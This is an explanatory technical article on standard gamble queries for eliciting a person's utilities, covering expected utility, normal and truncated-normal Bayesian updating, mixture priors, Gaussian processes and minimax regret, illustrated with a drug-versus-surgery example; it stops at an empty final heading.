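# Standard gamble queries: updating a normal distribution over a person's utilities

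## What a standard gamble query asks

A standard gamble query is a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome under consideration with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Economists and decision analysts use such choices to measure how good an outcome is to a particular person. Health economists use them to score states of health, and computer scientists build them into decision-support systems, which are programs that recommend a course of action based on some information about the user's preferences. A few answers can't determine those preferences completely, so some systems keep a probability distribution, often a normal one, over the user's possible preferences and update it after each answer.

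A patient with a serious illness has two possible treatments. A drug leads to full recovery with probability 0.2 and a chronic condition, x, with probability 0.8. Surgery leads to full recovery with probability 0.72 and death with probability 0.28. A doctor can get these probabilities from medical records, but the right treatment also depends on how bad this patient would find life with x, which the records do not show.

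### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

Full recovery, condition x and death are the outcomes of this decision, the things the patient cares about for their own sake. The drug and the surgery are gambles (many papers say "lotteries"), since each leads to one outcome or another with known probabilities. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how good it is to the person. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities that the option gives to the outcomes:

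EU(option) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given the option) × u(o).

Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option for which this average is highest. If death has utility 0 and full recovery has utility 1, the two treatments compare as follows.

| Option | Full recovery | Condition x | Death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.8 u(x) |
| Surgery | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

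The drug is better when 0.2 + 0.8 u(x) exceeds 0.72, which means when u(x) is above 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65.

A ranking of the three outcomes would not be enough to choose a treatment, though it would be much easier to ask for. It leaves out strength of preference, meaning how far the middle outcome lies from the other two. Nearly everyone would put recovery first, x second and death last. But a patient with this ranking should take the drug if u(x) is 0.8, which gives the drug an expected utility of 0.84, and have the surgery if u(x) is 0.5, which gives the drug only 0.60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a more everyday example, a walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 4, 2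 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 against 4.

The same need arises outside medicine. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, studied software that suggests formatting to someone writing slides. The software has to infer what the writer wants and may be wrong, so it must weigh the effort a good suggestion would save against the nuisance of a bad one, taking into account the probability of each. Knowing only that the writer prefers good suggestions to bad ones is not enough to decide whether to offer one.

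Setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1 doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility. Suppose we replace every utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each option's expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, so the options stay in the same order. We can choose a and b to give any two outcomes whatever utilities we like, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. The Celsius scale similarly assigns numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water, which fixes the number for every other temperature. With the utilities of the worst and best outcomes fixed, u(x) is the only unknown in the treatment decision.

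Utilities measured this way can't be compared between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Two patients may both have u(x) = 0.75 even though the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters far more to one of them. A system can still use earlier patients' answers to predict a new patient's answer, but the prediction only concerns where x falls between that patient's own two endpoints, not who would suffer more.

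### What one choice shows

With the scale in place, the gamble's worth follows in two lines:

EU(gamble) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

EU(x for sure) = u(x).

A person who prefers x for sure has u(x) above p, and a person who prefers the gamble has u(x) below p. If the two are equally good to them, u(x) = p, and that value of p is their indifference probability. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring preferences this way in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and made it standard in the 1940s. They also showed which conditions on preferences justify it. The person must be able to compare any two options, and their preferences must not form a cycle. If x lies between best and worst, there must be some p at which the gamble and x are equally good (continuity). Mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability,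 must not reverse the preference between them (independence). Real people break these conditions, especially independence, so the bound on u(x) inferred from a choice may be wrong.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a typical medical wording. The patient imagines having a condition that limits their activities in specific ways, which the interviewer describes in detail. The interviewer then describes a hypothetical new experimental pill, taken only once, that cures the condition p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death, and asks, "Would you take the pill?" For condition x with p at 65 percent, a yes means that u(x) is below 0.65, which favours surgery, while a no favours the drug treatment.

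Researchers who use the method have to specify each option more exactly. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) reports a British survey on seizures caused by brain tumours. Respondents compared ten years in the described state with a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within one week. Both ten-year periods ended in death. If their lengths had differed, respondents might have been trading length of life as well as its quality, and their answers would no longer have been about the state alone.

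The endpoints need not be perfect health and death. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, illustrates the interview with a choice between a certain good reconstruction and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. In *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* (Blome, Kähler and colleagues, 2021), a German study of melanoma treatment, the top of the scale was life without the treatment's side effects or a recurrence of the cancer, which need not be perfect health. A utility of 0.9 on that scale is not comparable with a 0.9 from the British survey, so pooling the two would be a mistake. A state that the patient considers worse than death is also a problem, because death is then no longer the worst outcome and 0 should be assigned to a different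 one.

Death can also be too large a stake. Robinson and colleagues wanted the utility of a single day with a seizure, and few people can think sensibly about risking their life to avoid one bad day. For these short states they used a chained gamble, in which the bad result is an intermediate state instead of death. If that state has utility h, the gamble has utility p + (1 − p)h, which equals the utility of x at indifference. Respondents had first valued the intermediate state against death, at 0.318 on average. If h is 0.318, someone indifferent at p = 0.5 has a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.318 = 0.659 for the day with the seizure.

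### Looking for indifference, or asking once

The classical procedure keeps x fixed and changes p until the person's preference switches. In titration, the interviewer lowers p in small steps from the top, while in the "ping-pong" method the interviewer alternates between high and low values and closes in on the switching point. Robinson and colleagues instead showed all the steps at once, in a list of eleven rows with the chance of death running from 100% to 0%. Respondents marked their choice in each row. Blome and colleagues skipped the steps and had patients write down the highest risk of death they would accept.

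Steps of ten percentage points are too coarse when people will accept only tiny risks. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse result and went down as far as 1 in 1,000,000, stopping when the participant accepted. If someone refused at 1 in 10 and accepted at 1 in 100, the researchers took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.032, as the indifference point. This choice is a convention, because the two answers fit any value between 0.01 and 0.1 equally well.

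In a binary search, each choice halves the range in which u(x) can lie. Suppose the patient's u(x) is 0.7 and every answer is correct. Offered p = 0.5, the patient takes x for sure, so u(x) is above 0.5. At 0.75 the patient takes the gamble, and at 0.625 and then 0.6875 the patient takes x. After these four choices, u(x) lies between 0.6875 and 0.75, and three more would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

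Most of that effort is unnecessary for the drug-or-surgery decision. The third answer leaves u(x) between 0.625 and 0.75, with the decision still open, and the fourth settles it in favour of the drug. A single query at p = 0.65 would have settled it. The other way to use the gamble can avoid this extra effort by asking one yes-or-no query, recording the bound, and then considering whether the next query should concern x at all. Chajewska and colleagues worked on prenatal testing, where the decision had more than 70 possible outcomes. Seven choices for each outcome would come to about 500, so their adaptive method often moves to a different outcome after one answer.

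The two uses also require different answers from the person. Hui and Boutilier reserve the name "standard gamble query" for the request to state the indifference probability, and call the yes-or-no version a "bound query". They judge that people find it practically impossible to give a precise indifference probability with confidence, and that a yes or no is easier. But a yes or no only narrows the range of u(x), while a stated probability fixes it. The advantage of yes-or-no questions also shrinks as a search for indifference continues, because the questions get closer to the indifference point, where Chajewska and colleagues note that answers are least reliable. A query at 0.65 has the same problem if the patient's utility is 0.66.

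Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, keep the set of all utility functions that fit the answers so far, for amounts of money scaled from 0 to 1. Each new query uses the sure amount whose utility is most uncertain and sets p at the middle of the remaining range. In their example, the utility of the amount 0.1 initially lies between 0.1 and 1, so the first query offers that amount against a gamble with p = 0.55, and either answer halves the range. They prove that the set shrinks to the true utility function, but the proof assumes that no answer is mistaken. A wrong answer can permanently exclude the true function. The method also treats all functions in the set alike, even when experience with other people makes some values far more plausible than others.

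### A probability distribution over an unknown utility

A probability distribution can represent that extra knowledge. The patient's u(x) is a single number and need not be random. The distribution describes the system's uncertainty about that number by spreading a total probability of 1 over its possible values. Chajewska and colleagues suggest learning the initial distribution from databases of earlier patients' utilities.

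The normal distribution, or Gaussian, is the familiar symmetrical bell curve. It has two parameters. The mean μ is the centre of the curve, and the standard deviation σ measures its width. The height of the curve at a value u is

exp(−(u − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)),

and the probability of any range of values is the area under the curve across it. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. If, purely for illustration, a system starts with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.15 for condition x, it gives odds of roughly two to one that u(x) is between 0.55 and 0.85. The area above 0.65 is about 0.63, so the drug is probably the better treatment for this patient, though far from certainly. Just over 2% of the area lies above 1, where no utility can be, and Chajewska and colleagues accordingly cut the curve off at 0 and 1.

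The assumption that utilities follow a bell curve is sometimes a poor one. For the mildest of the three seizures in the British survey, Robinson and colleagues report a mean utility of 0.607 and a standard deviation of 0.372. A distribution with a single peak, confined to the range from 0 to 1, cannot have a standard deviation above one third. The respondents' answers must therefore have clustered around more than one value, so a single bell curve would misdescribe them.

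Bayes' rule gives the revision after an answer. The distribution before the answer is the prior and the one after it is the posterior. For each candidate value of u(x),

posterior probability = prior probability × probability of the answer if that value were true, divided by the overall probability of the answer.

The division makes the results add up to 1 again. Suppose u(x) could only be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with prior probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The system offers p = 0.6 and the patient chooses the certain outcome x. A patient who never errs would give this answer with probability 0 if u(x) were 0.5, and with probability 1 if it were 0.7 or 0.9. The products are 0, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 gives posterior probabilities of 0, 0.57 and 0.43. If patients sometimes pick the option they like less, the probability of this answer when u(x) is 0.5 is a small positive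 number instead of 0, so 0.5 becomes less likely but is not ruled out. With a normal prior, the system applies the same rule at every point of the curve, so an error-free choice of x at p = 0.6 removes everything to the left of 0.6 and scales up the rest.

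## Choosing the starting distribution over utilities

Bayes' rule needs a prior, which the system's designers have to choose. Their best evidence about a new patient is usually what earlier patients said about the same outcomes. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) worked out how to turn a database of such answers into a probability distribution, either normal or more complex.

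### One outcome

With u(x) as the only unknown, the designers need a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose that 40 earlier patients have stated their indifference probabilities for condition x, and the average is 0.625. Chajewska and Koller would combine this average with a guess made beforehand, which counts as some number n₀ of imaginary patients:

estimated mean = (n₀ × guess + n × average) / (n₀ + n).

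If the guess is 0.5 and counts as 10 patients, and the 40 real patients average 0.625, the estimate is (10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.625) / 50 = 0.6. The guess would strongly affect the estimate with 5 real patients and barely affect it with 500.

The standard deviation takes more care, because people's answers are noisy. Chajewska and Koller treat a stated utility as the true one plus a normally distributed error with mean zero, so the variances (squared standard deviations) add up. If stated utilities have a standard deviation of 0.18 and the error has one of 0.10, the true utilities have one of √(0.18² − 0.10²), or about 0.15. The designers can't separate the two sources of spread with one answer per patient about one outcome, so they need repeated answers or some further assumption. They should also use the spread among patients rather than the uncertainty about the average, which is only about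 0.03 here. Using that figure would make the system treat every new patient as almost certainly typical.

The running example therefore uses a normal prior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.15, replacing the illustrative mean of 0.7 used earlier. Under this prior, surgery is the better treatment, with an expected utility of 0.72 against 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 for the drug. The probability that u(x) is above 0.65, where the drug would be better, is about 0.37.

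Lowering the mean by 0.1 switched the recommendation before the patient answered any questions, so it matters a good deal whose answers are in the database. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A database of patients living with x might then overstate how a newly diagnosed patient rates it, though the experienced patients are arguably better informed. The method of asking also matters. Chajewska and Koller had answers from standard gambles and from a visual analogue scale, a line on which the respondent marks how good each outcome is. They treated these as separate databases because the two methods are known to give very different numbers.

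### Probability outside the range from 0 to 1

A normal distribution gives some probability to values below 0 and above 1, which are impossible for utilities on this scale. This hardly matters for the prior in the running example. About 0.4% of its probability lies above 1 and almost none below 0, and cutting off both tails lowers the mean from 0.600 to 0.598.

Truncation matters much more with a wide prior. Designers who know little about x might choose a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts 23% of the probability above 1 and 4% below 0. If the software uses the mean of 0.7, the drug has an expected utility of 0.76 and is preferred to surgery. If the software first truncates the distribution to the range from 0 to 1, the mean drops to 0.58, the drug's expected utility falls to 0.67, and surgery is preferred.

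The designers can avoid the discrepancy by choosing a curve that has the intended mean and standard deviation after the cut. But as the original curve gets wider, the part between 0 and 1 flattens towards a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.29. No truncated normal distribution can therefore match answers as scattered as those about the mildest seizure in the British survey.

### Several outcomes

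When a decision has several uncertain outcomes, a joint normal distribution over their utilities has a mean and a variance for each utility and a covariance for each pair. The covariance is the average, over people, of the product of the two utilities' deviations from their means. It is positive if people who rate one outcome unusually high also tend to rate the other unusually high.

Covariances allow the system to learn about one outcome from a question about another. Suppose that the database also covers y, a milder condition that plays no part in the treatment decision, with mean 0.75, standard deviation 0.1 and a covariance of 0.009 with x. That is a correlation of 0.009 / (0.15 × 0.1) = 0.6. If the system learned u(y) exactly, the mean for x would become

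0.6 + (0.009 / 0.1²) × (u(y) − 0.75).

For u(y) = 0.85 this gives 0.69, and the standard deviation for x falls from 0.15 to 0.12. The drug is now the better choice (0.752 against 0.72), although nobody has asked the patient about x. With a covariance of zero, the answer about y would not have changed the distribution for x. A yes-or-no answer about y is weaker evidence than its exact utility but moves the estimate for x in the same way.

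The starting distribution is hard to estimate because it has so many covariances. A joint normal distribution over n utilities has n means, n variances and n(n − 1)/2 covariances. Chajewska and Koller's data on prenatal testing covered 22 outcomes, which requires 275 numbers, but included complete interviews from only 51 of 70 women. Longer interviews would not easily fix this, since interviewers in this field got through about ten outcomes an hour. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

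### Splitting utility into parts

Outcomes often share attributes, which can reduce the number of unknowns. An outcome in the prenatal decision combines the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how the pregnancy is lost, what the parents know about the fetus, and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. These attributes have 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2 possible values, giving 108 combinations. But the utility may be a sum of smaller functions, each depending on only some of the attributes.

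Chajewska and Koller count the savings for four attributes A, B, C and D with three values each, which make 81 outcomes. Suppose that

u(A, B, C, D) = u₁(A) + u₂(B, C) + u₃(C, D).

The three tables have 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 entries, but 17 numbers are enough to determine all 81 utilities. Moving a constant from u₁ to u₂ leaves every total unchanged, which makes one entry redundant. Moving an amount that depends only on C from u₂ to u₃ also leaves every total unchanged, which makes three more redundant. For the prenatal decision, Chajewska and colleagues give a split that needs 27 numbers instead of 108. A joint normal distribution over 27 unknowns has 405 means, variances and covariances, while one over 108 has 5,994. Since each utility is a sum of parts, a joint normal distribution over the parts gives one over the utilities.

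However, the split has to be roughly right. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) point out that a woman who has had a miscarriage would generally want to conceive again, but one can't assume this of a woman who hasn't. The value of a future pregnancy depends on whether this one was lost, so a split that puts miscarriage and future pregnancy in separate parts will misstate some utilities. Asking people how their utilities decompose doesn't help much, because a part has no meaning to them without the rest of the outcome.

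Chajewska and Koller instead search through possible splits, adding or removing one attribute at a time, and score each split by how probable it makes the answers in the database. Their error term includes both departures from the split and respondents' mistakes, so a bad split can make consistent respondents look noisy.

### Groups of people who differ

A single bell curve is a bad description of a population with two or more distinct attitudes. A mixture of normals gives each group t its own mean μ_t and covariance matrix Σ_t (the table of variances and covariances), and weights the groups by their shares π_t of the population:

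p(u) = sum over groups t of π_t × Normal(u; μ_t, Σ_t).

Suppose that half of all patients come from a group whose mean utility for condition x is 0.47 and half from a group whose mean is 0.73, each with a standard deviation of 0.075. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 0.6 and 0.15, but the mixture puts only 13% of its probability between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with 26% for the running example's normal prior. Because fewer patients are in the middle, a single query will more often show clearly which treatment suits a patient.

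The database doesn't record who belongs to which group, and some answers are missing. Chajewska and Koller handle both problems with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from rough values for the groups' means and covariances. For each respondent, it computes the probability of belonging to each group and fills in expected values for any missing answers. It then re-estimates every group, weighting each respondent by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. In the two-group example, a respondent with a utility of 0.65 belongs to the upper group with probability 0.91, so that person counts as 0.91 of a member of the upper group and 0.09 of a member of the lower.

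On the prenatal data, Chajewska and Koller compared models with one, two and three groups, and three scored best for both methods of asking. Models also scored higher when the groups could split their utilities differently. I put more weight on the existence of distinct groups than on the particular groups found. In their tests on artificial data with two groups, samples of 10 to 100 people always produced the same pair of structures, whatever the true ones were. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the true structures or come within one attribute of them, and the prenatal database had 51. They also decline to treat their models as the true structure of the population.

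Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues group people by the decisions their utilities imply. The distance between two utility functions is the average loss from giving each person the treatment best for the other. In the drug-or-surgery case, patients with u(x) of 0.1 and 0.6 are at distance zero, since surgery is best for both. Patients at 0.6 and 0.7 are at distance 0.04, because each would lose 0.04 in expected utility by taking the other's treatment. This grouping is convenient for giving advice but can't be reused for a different decision, because the groups would change if surgery became safer or riskier.

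### A curve over money or another quantity

Sometimes the outcomes are amounts, such as sums of money or years of life, and the unknown is a whole utility curve. The starting distribution can then be a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves under which the utilities of any finite set of amounts are jointly normal. The designers specify a mean function, which is their best guess at the curve, and a covariance function, which determines how strongly the utilities of two amounts vary together.

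Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, use a correlation that falls with the distance d between two amounts:

c(d) = (1 + √5 d/γ + 5d²/(3γ²)) × exp(−√5 d/γ).

The range parameter γ controls how quickly the correlation between the utilities of two amounts falls as the amounts get further apart. With amounts scaled from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.97 for amounts 0.1 apart, 0.52 for amounts 0.5 apart and 0.14 for amounts 1 apart. Learning the utility of one amount therefore gives a lot of information about the utilities of nearby amounts and little about those of distant ones.

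The usual alternatives are to fit a standard formula, such as an exponential curve, or to draw straight lines between the assessed points. Gu and colleagues show that the straight lines are the average prediction of the Wiener process, a Gaussian process whose sample curves are very jagged. They compared the methods on simulated people who answered without error. When the true utility was the amount raised to the power 0.7, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were as follows.

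| Method | 4 assessed points | 7 assessed points |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Straight lines | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |

More points didn't help the exponential curve because it had the wrong shape. The Gaussian process's initial mean function was also wrong, but the data could correct it. For some strongly curved exponential utilities, straight lines were more accurate than the Gaussian process with four points, though not with seven. An ordinary Gaussian process also has the unbounded tails of the normal distribution, and it doesn't guarantee that more money has a higher utility.

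The same device can carry information from one person to another. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, multiply a covariance between items by a covariance between users, so that people with similar characteristics have similar priors. They tested it on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people in Japan, where tastes vary by region. In each round, covariances learned from only 50 earlier users gave new users better recommendations than default settings did. The queries asked users to compare two kinds of sushi, without gambles, so the experiment is better evidence for the prior than for using it with standard gambles.

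### Averaging over utility functions

With any of these priors, the system computes each option's expected utility under every candidate utility function, averages the results over the distribution, and recommends the option with the highest average. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) objects that the resulting decisions depend on how each utility function is represented.

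Suppose a patient is equally likely to be of two types, one with u(x) = 0.2 and the other with u(x) = 0.9, and must choose between x for sure and a gamble with utility 0.6 for both types. The average utility of x is 0.55, so the gamble is better. Now multiply all the second type's utilities by 10. This changes none of that type's preferences, but x now has utility 9 for that type and the gamble has utility 6. The averages become (0.2 + 9)/2 = 4.6 for x and (0.6 + 6)/2 = 3.3 for the gamble, so x is now better.

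Giving every type the same best outcome at 1 and the same worst outcome at 0 rules out the multiplication by 10. Each candidate then has only one numerical form, so the average is well defined. This scaling still assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to both types. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues note that the worst outcome on a list may not be equally bad for everyone, and that analysts commonly add the decision maker's own death to the list, presuming that death is equally bad for everyone.

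The choice of endpoints matters even when both types share them. Suppose the designers fix x at 0 and the best outcome at 1 for both types. The gamble is then worth (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 to the first type and (0.6 − 0.9)/0.1 = −3 to the second, for an average of −1.25. Since x is worth 0, x again has the higher average utility. Both scales represent the same preferences and use shared anchors, but they lead to opposite choices. Death and full health are a reasonable pair for a medical decision, but the designers need a reason for choosing them other than the patients' choices between gambles.

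The problem arises only while the best option differs between candidates. Once the answers show that u(x) is above 0.65, the drug is best for every remaining candidate, so rescaling cannot change the recommendation.

### Keeping only bounds

If there is no database, or the new patient may be unlike the people in it, the system can do without a distribution. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, keep only the set C of utility functions consistent with the answers so far. The regret of an option under a particular utility function is the expected utility lost by choosing it instead of the best option:

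regret(d, u) = highest EU under u − EU(d, u).

The system finds each option's largest regret over C and recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest. Before the patient answers any queries, u(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The drug's worst case is u(x) = 0, where it loses 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52. Surgery's worst case is u(x) = 1, where it loses 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The system therefore recommends surgery, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.28, provided the patient's utility function is in C.

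The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the patient prefers x for sure to a gamble with p = 0.4. The drug's largest regret falls to 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20, so minimising the largest regret now favours the drug. But if the system starts from the running prior and restricts it to values between 0.4 and 1, the mean is about 0.63, the drug is worth about 0.70 and surgery is still better. There is a 60% chance that surgery is the right treatment. This probability does not affect the regret criterion, which gives the patient who rates x at 1 as much weight as the far more typical patient who rates it at 0.6. That wastes information if the prior is sound, but the guarantee may well be worth the loss if the prior came from the wrong population.

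The guarantee also tends to be pessimistic. In Wang and Boutilier's simulations of a bidder in three auctions, with 27 possible decisions, the average guaranteed bound took about 20 queries to fall below 0.1, while the actual loss was below 0.1 after 5. A system that waits for a tight guarantee will therefore ask many questions that don't improve the decision. The simulated bidders always answered correctly, but the guarantee fails if a wrong answer excludes the true utility function.

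Wang and Boutilier also describe a compromise where the system uses a prior to choose its questions but not the final option. In a flight-booking problem, they drew simulated travellers' utilities from a truncated normal distribution with variance 0.03 and gave the system a crude approximation of it made of three flat distributions. The actual loss reached zero within four queries in every run. Losses still fell quickly with a single flat prior, which was wrong for these travellers. A wrong prior used this way may require extra questions, but the guarantee still holds.

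Boutilier's objection about scales also applies to minimising the largest regret, though. With the two types above, the largest regret is 0.4 for x and 0.3 for the gamble, so the gamble is the better choice. Multiplying the second type's utilities by 10 raises the gamble's largest regret to 3, which makes x the better choice, as it did with averages.

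## Updating the normal distribution after an answer

An error-free answer removes the part of the prior on one side of the offered probability p. If the patient takes x for sure, the part below p is removed, and if the patient takes the gamble, the part above p is removed. Rescaling the remainder gives a truncated normal distribution. Burkardt (2014), in *The Truncated Normal Distribution*, calls the original distribution the parent. The truncated distribution has a different mean and standard deviation from its parent, so the system has to calculate new ones.

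### One answer about one outcome

The formulas use the standard normal curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its height at z is φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Let μ and σ be the prior mean and standard deviation of u(x), and let

z = (p − μ)/σ,

which is the distance from the prior mean to the cut, measured in standard deviations. Then:

| | Patient takes x for sure | Patient takes the gamble |
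|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 − Φ(z) | Φ(z) |
| Size of the shift, h | φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) | φ(z) / Φ(z) |
| New mean | μ + σh | μ − σh |
| New variance | σ²(1 + zh − h²) | σ²(1 − zh − h²) |

The quantity h is how far the mean moves, in prior standard deviations. Because the slope of φ(t) is −tφ(t), the area under tφ(t) to the right of z is φ(z). Dividing that area by 1 − Φ(z), the probability that t exceeds z, gives h, the average of t above z.

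In the running example, u(x) has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.15. If the system offers p = 0.7, then z = 0.1/0.15 = 0.667, φ(z) = 0.319 and Φ(z) = 0.748. If the patient takes x for sure, h is 0.319/0.252 = 1.265, so the new mean is 0.6 + 0.15 × 1.265 = 0.790. The new variance is 0.0225 × (1 + 0.667 × 1.265 − 1.265²) = 0.0055, so the new standard deviation is 0.074.

| Answer at p = 0.7 | Probability | Mean of u(x) | Standard deviation |
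|---|---|---|---|
| x for sure | 0.252 | 0.790 | 0.074 |
| Gamble | 0.748 | 0.536 | 0.109 |

The two posterior means, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average to the prior mean: 0.252 × 0.790 + 0.748 × 0.536 = 0.600. This holds for any prior and any p. If the answer would raise the estimate on average, the estimate should already have been higher.

The less likely answer must therefore move the mean further. Here the patient is about three times as likely to take the gamble as to take x, so taking x moves the mean about three times as far (0.190 against 0.064). Taking x also leaves less uncertainty. It removes the lower three quarters of the curve and leaves a thin tail, most of it close to 0.7, so the variance falls by 76%. Taking the gamble removes only the upper quarter, and the variance falls by 47%. The expected reduction before asking is 54%.

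If the patient takes x, the drug's expected utility rises to 0.832, compared with 0.72 for surgery. This settles the decision, because every remaining value of u(x) is above 0.65, the threshold above which the drug is better. If the patient takes the gamble, the drug's expected utility falls to 0.629, so surgery is better on average. But 16% of the remaining probability lies between 0.65 and 0.7, where the drug would be the better treatment.

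These figures ignore the fact that no utility can exceed 1. Burkardt also gives formulas for a curve cut at both ends, at a and b. With A = (a − μ)/σ, B = (b − μ)/σ and Z = Φ(B) − Φ(A), they are

mean = μ + σ(φ(A) − φ(B))/Z,

variance = σ² × [1 + (Aφ(A) − Bφ(B))/Z − ((φ(A) − φ(B))/Z)²].

Setting a = 0.7 and b = 1 changes the mean after the "sure" answer from 0.790 to 0.786 and the standard deviation from 0.074 to 0.067. The upper limit matters more here than in the prior because the area above 1 is 0.4% of the whole curve but 1.5% of the part above 0.7. The correction is still small, and the rest of the example leaves it out.

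### Outcomes the patient was not asked about

The answer about x should also change the system's beliefs about correlated outcomes. Let y now be a condition somewhat worse than x, not the milder one used earlier. Its utility has mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6 with u(x). The covariance is 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the line that predicts u(y) from u(x) has a slope of 0.018/0.0225 = 0.8.

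This relation survives the answer. The patient's choice depends only on u(x), so if the system already knew u(x), hearing the choice would tell it nothing more about y. The answer changes which values of u(x) are possible, and the estimate for y follows along the same line:

new mean of u(y) = 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.790 − 0.6) = 0.652.

The variance of u(y) has two parts. The part that u(x) doesn't explain, 0.2² × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.0256, stays the same. The part that comes from uncertainty about u(x) equals the slope squared times the variance of u(x), and it shrinks from 0.0144 to 0.64 × 0.0055 = 0.0035. The total is 0.0291, so the standard deviation of u(y) falls from 0.2 to 0.171. If the patient had taken the gamble, u(y) would have a mean of 0.449 and a standard deviation of 0.182.

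After the "sure" answer, the slope is still 0.8, but the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.35 because u(x) now varies much less while the unexplained part of u(y) varies as much as before. Software that kept using the stored correlation of 0.6 would get later updates wrong.

Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, give the same rule in matrix form for any number of cut and uncut variables. In one of their examples, the first of three variables is cut, the second is correlated with the first, and the third is correlated with the second but not with the first. The cut reduces the second variable's variance from 2 to 0.898 but doesn't change the third variable's mean or variance. So a query about x gives the system no information about an outcome that is uncorrelated with x, even if that outcome is correlated with y.

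The formulas also cover comparisons in which both options have unknown utilities. In *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, Li and Zhu (2024) study software that proposes several plans, such as maps of police zones for Atlanta, to an official whose criteria are only partly known. If the official prefers one plan to another, the difference D between two unknown quantities must exceed a known threshold. A standard gamble query is the special case in which D is u(x) and the threshold is p. After the answer, the mean of any utility that has covariance c with D moves by ch/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of D. For u(y) this is 0.018 × 1.265/0.15 = 0.152, as before. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of update to predict how an expert's comparison would change its estimates, adding a variance term for errors in the expert's answers.

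### Why the posterior is no longer normal

After the "sure" answer, the probability density of u(x) is zero below 0.7, jumps to its highest value at 0.7, and then decreases like one side of a bell curve. Its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for any symmetrical distribution, is about 1.2.

The distribution of u(y) isn't exactly normal either, but it is very close. u(y) is the sum of a skewed part inherited from u(x) and an independent normal part, and the skewed part now accounts for only 12% of the variance, so the skewness of u(y) is about 0.05. If the system treats u(y) as normal with mean 0.652 and standard deviation 0.171, its probability that u(y) is above any given value is wrong by less than half a percentage point.

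Chajewska and colleagues describe the joint posterior as a "strip" of a normal distribution and note that the expected value of one utility is no longer always a linear function of another. The expected value of u(y) is still linear in u(x), as shown above, but the expected value of u(x) is no longer linear in u(y). Before the answer, an increase of 0.3 in u(y) always raised the expected value of u(x) by 0.135. Afterwards, going from u(y) = 0.2 to 0.5 raises it only from 0.745 to 0.767, while going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises it from 0.767 to 0.810. The increase is smaller at low values of u(y) because the answer rules out values of u(x) below 0.7, which keeps the expected value from falling further. This is inconvenient because their procedure for choosing the next query assumes linearity, and the next query may well be about y.

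*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves that if a person's answers are consistent and error-free, the exact posterior is the original joint normal distribution restricted to the region that satisfies all of them. For a single outcome, that region is an interval, and the formulas above are enough. Once the patient has answered queries about several correlated outcomes, the probability of the region generally has no simple formula. The system then has to estimate it by random sampling or replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution.

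### Refitting a normal distribution

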